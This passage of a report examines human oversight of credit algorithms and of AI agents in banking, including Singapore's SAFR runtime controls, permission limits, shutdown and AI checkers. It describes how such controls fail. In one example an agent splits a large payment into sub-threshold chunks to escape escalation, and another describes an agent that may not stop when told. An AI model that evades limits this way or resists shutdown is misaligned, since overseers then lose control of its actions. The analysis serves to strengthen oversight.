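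Appeals can help the lender find such faults. When a reviewer reverses a refusal and makes the loan, the lender finds out whether the applicant repays. If most successful appeals come from people returning from parental leave, and nearly all of them repay, the model probably misjudges that group. The lender can then correct the model for everyone. People who appeal aren't typical of all rejected applicants, so their repayment rate doesn't show how many of the other refusals were wrong.

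Another reply is that a person can give reasons and answer for the result. American lenders can produce reasons automatically, so this is not a strong argument for a human decision-maker. But a person can also respond to the customer. She can say why Anna's letter did or didn't change her mind, and Anna can answer back.

The accountability argument holds only if the accountable person has real control over the result. It therefore applies more to the manager who chose the cutoffs and the caseload than to the officer who signed the refusal.

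### Making firms prove that review works

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the organisation. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. Banks don't answer to voters, but a financial supervisor could ask them for the same evidence.

Existing records often can't show how a human review was carried out. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a user discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Thokozile Phiri asks whether an organisation could later show what a reviewer saw, which version of the model she used, how confident the model was and whether she could still intervene. Another participant, Royce Priem, replies that a firm can't reconstruct some of this afterwards and has to record it when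 the decision is made. These are individual opinions, and one of the two promotes her own framework for such records, but the point about timing is sound, because a bank that updates its model every month may be unable to establish later what an officer saw in March.

Better records would still show only that reviewers had a fair chance to catch a mistake. To show that they use that chance, the bank needs to test them on cases with known errors. For appeals, it could report how many refusals its reviewers reverse and how those loans perform. A reversal rate of zero over several thousand appeals would suggest that reviewers are not considering the appeals, because no credit model makes so few mistakes.

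### Evidence and fairness

Some of this dispute is about facts. Researchers could plant wrong refusals to test whether reviewers catch them, and compare lenders before and after they introduce appeals to test whether appeals help. Green's claim that oversight rules encourage organisations to adopt bad systems is also empirical, but it is much harder to test because nobody sees which systems a firm would have abandoned under a different rule. Elish makes a factual claim about who gets the blame, but her objection to blaming them is moral.

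Other claims are about fairness, and better data alone can't settle them. Someone may believe that a bank owes Anna a hearing before it denies her a home loan, even if hearings rarely change the result. On this view, people shouldn't have to accept an important decision from a system that can't listen to them. Someone else may reply that the bank owes her an accurate decision, and that a slower, less accurate one isn't fairer just because a person made it. Hearings also cost money, and other borrowers pay for them through higher interest rates.

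The fairness argument deserves less weight when the person hearing Anna's case lacks the time or authority to change the decision, because the hearing then doesn't give her what the argument's supporters want for her. It may leave her worse off than an openly automatic refusal if she spends weeks gathering documents that nobody reads.

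## How can people oversee AI agents that act at machine speed?

People can't approve every action when an AI agent takes thousands a day. Firms can set limits in advance on what the agent may do, have software check each action against those limits, and send only a few to a person for approval. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published a framework of this kind with financial firms in July 2026, but no published test seems to show how many harmful actions it would stop.

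### What agents do in late 2026

Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A person still handles the last step in much of this work. In anti-money-laundering teams, for example, an agent can analyse the transactions behind an alert and draft a report on the customer for an analyst to review, as Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) describes. In an illustration from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, opening a bank account involves five to seven agents and two to four teams of people who oversee them.

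Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes agents that carry out routine payments and treasury transactions within set mandates, and others that review documents for wealth managers. The firms that supplied case studies for the MAS framework include Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, the Singaporean bank OCBC and the insurer Manulife, according to Fintech News Singapore. Lim reports that DBS, Singapore's largest bank, is testing agents for complex workflows in Singapore, Hong Kong and elsewhere.

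Firms are more cautious about agents that change portfolios. Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, has asked why anyone would give an agent looser limits than they would give an experienced portfolio manager (*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, The Business Times, 2026).

Customers use agents too, and some let them log in to their accounts. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chia Der Jiun, the current head of MAS, advised against this in November 2026. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank, so the bank can't set a lower payment limit for the agent alone or block it without also blocking the customer. MAS wants to help develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would let a bank identify an agent and establish whom it acts for and what it may do before accepting its instructions.

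### What it costs to have people approve actions

Suppose a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs five minutes to review one:

| Share of actions referred | Reviews a day | Staff time | Reviewers on seven-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 17 hours | 2.4 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 167 hours | 24 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 833 hours | 119 |

Even a low referral rate can delay many tasks, because each task can involve many steps. If a task takes 12 actions and each has an independent 2% chance of referral, about 22% of tasks will wait for a person at least once. If the chance is 20%, about 93% will. Agents can also create referrals much faster than people can clear them. If 100 arrive in the same minute and each takes about five minutes to review, three reviewers will need nearly three hours.

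The letter to The Business Times that argued for measuring oversight cited a McKinsey estimate that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable costs of running a bank's AI agent for customer service. The estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. If fixed costs were half of the total, oversight would account for only about 36%. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI agents, doesn't give a sample size or explain how it measured the costs, so the figure is a poor basis for a bank's own budget.

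Oversight can make up a large share of an agent's cost without being too expensive. Suppose one run of an agent costs $1.00, including 73 cents for oversight and 22 cents for the AI model. If the model's price halves, oversight rises to 82% of the cost, even though the bank still spends 73 cents on it. McKinsey expects specialists to review 10% to 20% of agents' onboarding runs, and still estimates that the total cost of onboarding a customer could fall from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30.

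McKinsey recommends redesigning workflows so that fewer cases need review. A bank might do this by fixing a form that customers often fill in wrongly. It could also send fewer cases to reviewers without fixing anything, which saves the same staff time but lets more errors through. A manager who looks only at the cost of review can't tell which the bank has done.

### Limits that people set beforehand

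IBM (2026), which sells AI systems to banks, argues that reviewing every action is impractical and that people should often design and enforce an agent's limits instead. Limits on permissions are especially useful because they work even when nobody notices a mistake. For example, an agent that investigates money-laundering alerts needs to read transactions, but it doesn't need to be able to release frozen payments. If the bank never gives it that ability, a forged document can't cause it to release one.

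The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before launching an agent, a bank may write down the agent's purpose, which data and systems it can use, what actions it can take, and when a person should review or suspend it.

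A delay gives people time to catch an action that the bank couldn't undo, and it often causes little inconvenience. If a supplier's invoice is due on Friday, an agent can schedule the payment on Wednesday, which gives staff two days to cancel it. A delay doesn't suit an instant payment that a customer is waiting for, so the bank needs a lower cap on the amount of those payments.

Stopping an agent takes more planning than using a kill switch in trading, because the agent may be halfway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving a client's €2 million from bonds into shares, and staff shut it down after it has sold the bonds. The client is left holding cash, and somebody has to decide whether to buy the shares. The bank should also be able to cut off the agent's access to the bank's systems, since a faulty agent may not stop when instructed.

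Limits can also become outdated within hours. A payment limit that is sensible on a normal day may be far too high on the day criminals break into a large supplier's email. The letter to The Business Times describes asking an executive of an international bank whether the bank could adjust an agent's limits on the spot when circumstances change. The executive found this hard to answer and thought it needed more analysis.

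### One large payment under Singapore's framework

MAS's framework is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" means that the checks happen while the agent is working, between its decision to do something and the action itself. Rajah & Tann Asia describe four components:

- *Agent identity* matches each proposed action to a registered agent.
- The *controls repository* holds the firm's rules, which may come from its own policies, regulation or a customer's instructions.
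- The *disposition engine* applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
- The *audit log* keeps a record of every such choice, in a form that shows if anyone has tampered with it.

"Observe" lets an action go ahead but flags it for monitoring, as Fintech News Singapore explains. Firms write their own rules. For an agent that pays a bank's suppliers, they might be:

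| Proposed payment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to €25,000 to an approved supplier | Auto-execute |
| €25,000 to €250,000 to an approved supplier | Observe |
| Over €250,000, or any amount to an account that changed in the past 30 days | Escalate |
| Any amount to someone who isn't an approved supplier | Deny |

Now suppose the agent wants to pay €480,000 to an approved building contractor, whose account details changed three days ago after an email request.

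1. The agent fills in a record that SAFR calls the *governance envelope*. It states what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here the evidence is an invoice that matches the bank's purchase order.
2. Software checks the agent against the register. An unregistered agent would get no further.
3. The disposition engine retrieves the rules for supplier payments. Both the amount and the new account require escalation, so it holds the payment.
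4. An employee reviews it. The invoice and the purchase order are genuine, so the agent's file looks fine. She phones the contractor on the number the bank had before the email arrived, and learns that the contractor never changed its account. She refuses the payment.
5. The audit log records the proposed payment, the rules that applied and the outcome. The bank should also record whom she phoned, so that it can later tell a real check from a click.

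The phone call exposed the fraud. If the bank had given her only the agent's file and an approve button, she would probably have approved the payment to the criminal, and the log would have recorded it as properly authorised.

The rules above have at least two weaknesses. If the contractor's account had not changed, an agent could have split the €480,000 into 20 payments of €24,000, and every one would have gone through automatically. An agent might do this without bad intent, because large payments kept being held up. The bank therefore needs a limit on the total that all its agents can pay one supplier in a day. It also shouldn't rely on the agent to say that an account is new, since software can look up the date of the last change in the supplier database.

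According to Fintech News Singapore, firms can install SAFR by building the agent to produce a record before each action, or by putting a gateway between an existing agent and the systems it uses. A gateway is easier to add to an agent bought from a supplier, and the agent can't bypass it without another route into the firm's systems. But the gateway may receive only the payment instruction, without the agent's reasons for it.

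### Using AI to check AI

AI could also do the checking. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that some members of IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, are already experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system oversees another. Such a system can review every action without fatigue, so it could catch many mistakes that human reviews of a small sample would miss.

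An AI checker catches fewer of an agent's errors when the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 100 of its 10,000 daily actions wrong, and the checker caught 90% of errors in tests. If it does equally well on the agent's errors, only ten get through. But if 50 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding both models share, the checker might catch none of those and 90% of the rest, so 55 get through. The checker would also produce false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the 9,900 correct actions, people would have to sort through 243 flags a day to find 45 real errors.

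Two language models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text, or because both are versions of one company's model. In the forecasting study by Li and colleagues, even models from different companies tended to make large errors on the same events. Two models can also make the same error because they read the same misleading document. A second model that was given only the contractor's invoice and purchase order would have had no more reason to flag a problem than the first.

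A bank can reduce this problem by giving the checker different evidence, such as the supplier database, or by using fixed rules where they can do the check. A rule that compares two account numbers has none of a language model's blind spots. The bank should also test the checker on mistakes the agent has made, because a high score on invented errors may not carry over to real ones.

A related weakness is letting the agent decide when it needs checking. The Financial Stability Board's draft practices list low confidence in an AI's outputs as an example of when a person should intervene. Shankar S, who responded to the Board's consultation as an individual, objected that oversight should be independent of the system it oversees. The tests of language models on financial documents support this objection, since the models were often highly confident in wrong answers. Low confidence is still a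 useful reason to refer an action to a person, provided the bank also has triggers that don't depend on the agent's self-assessment.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

Several official frameworks include human approval. Singapore's government agency IMDA released a framework for AI agents in all industries in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should define important checkpoints that require a person's approval, according to Chambers. The Financial Stability Board's practices include approval checkpoints and dual authorisation for financial transactions, as Certavixx Technologies, a firm that responded to the consultation, notes.

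The costs strongly favour human approval for large sums. If a reviewer costs €60 an hour, a five-minute review costs €5. Reviewing payments of €480,000 covers its cost if it prevents the total loss of one payment in 96,000, whereas reviewing refunds of €50 would have to prevent the loss of one in ten.

But these sums assume that she checks each action properly. At five minutes each, she can review about 80 actions in a day. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she sees a bad one about every two and a half weeks, and people are poor at spotting things they rarely see. She may soon approve everything, and the bank can then blame her for whatever goes wrong. According to Shaping Tomorrow, firms told the Bank of England at roundtables that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and called for more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes instead. Those firms would also save money if supervisors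 expected fewer human reviews, but they may still be right about how reviewers behave.

Better targeting would lower the cost of review and help the reviewer stay attentive. If the bank narrowed its triggers until one referred action in 50 was wrong, the same reviewer would see one or two errors a day, which would give her a reason to keep looking. The bank would have to audit the actions it stopped referring, to make sure it wasn't letting errors through.

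A letter to The Business Times suggests asking what risk a human checkpoint is supposed to reduce, and whether it does. That is a better test than whether a person approved the action. If reviewers approve all of 5,000 escalated payments, they may not be checking them, or the triggers may be escalating only harmless ones. Planting errors among the payments could show which is happening. Where a reviewer can consult only the agent's own explanation of the action, a bank would probably do better to lower the agent's limits than to require the reviewer's approval.

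### What supervisors have left open

Singapore hasn't decided whether firms must use controls like SAFR. The framework isn't regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Answering a question about making it mandatory, MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, did not commit MAS to doing so or give a timetable, Fintech News Singapore reports. MAS's new guidelines on AI risk do cover agents, and MAS plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need. Firms could usefully ask for a minimum standard of evidence that escalated actions get a real check.

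American supervisors left AI agents out of their new guidance on model risk. In the bulletin announcing the guidance, the OCC (2026) wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". In June, the OCC still described the request as planned, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, and the agencies don't appear to have issued it by early December. A group of attorneys general wants Congress to bring agents under regulation, according to Pape's (2026) *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

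The OCC's November framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that follows fixed rules and can start transactions might be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework also describes a human on the loop as someone who actively monitors a system and has the "practical ability to intervene". By that standard, an employee watching a dashboard isn't on the loop for payments that an agent completes in a second, because she can't stop them in time.

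Although the framework doesn't set expectations for banks, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks how they structure human review, whether they can shut down an AI system in an emergency, and which staff may step in. A bank could answer all of these questions well and still not know what share of its agents' mistakes its reviewers catch.

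Responsibility for agents' autonomous actions is also legally uncertain, according to Chambers. If a customer's own agent sends €20,000 to a fraudster, the customer, her bank and the company that made the agent could each argue that one of the others should have stopped the payment. A "Know Your Agent" protocol could help settle the dispute by recording what the customer had allowed the agent to do, but lawmakers or courts would still have to decide who bears the loss.
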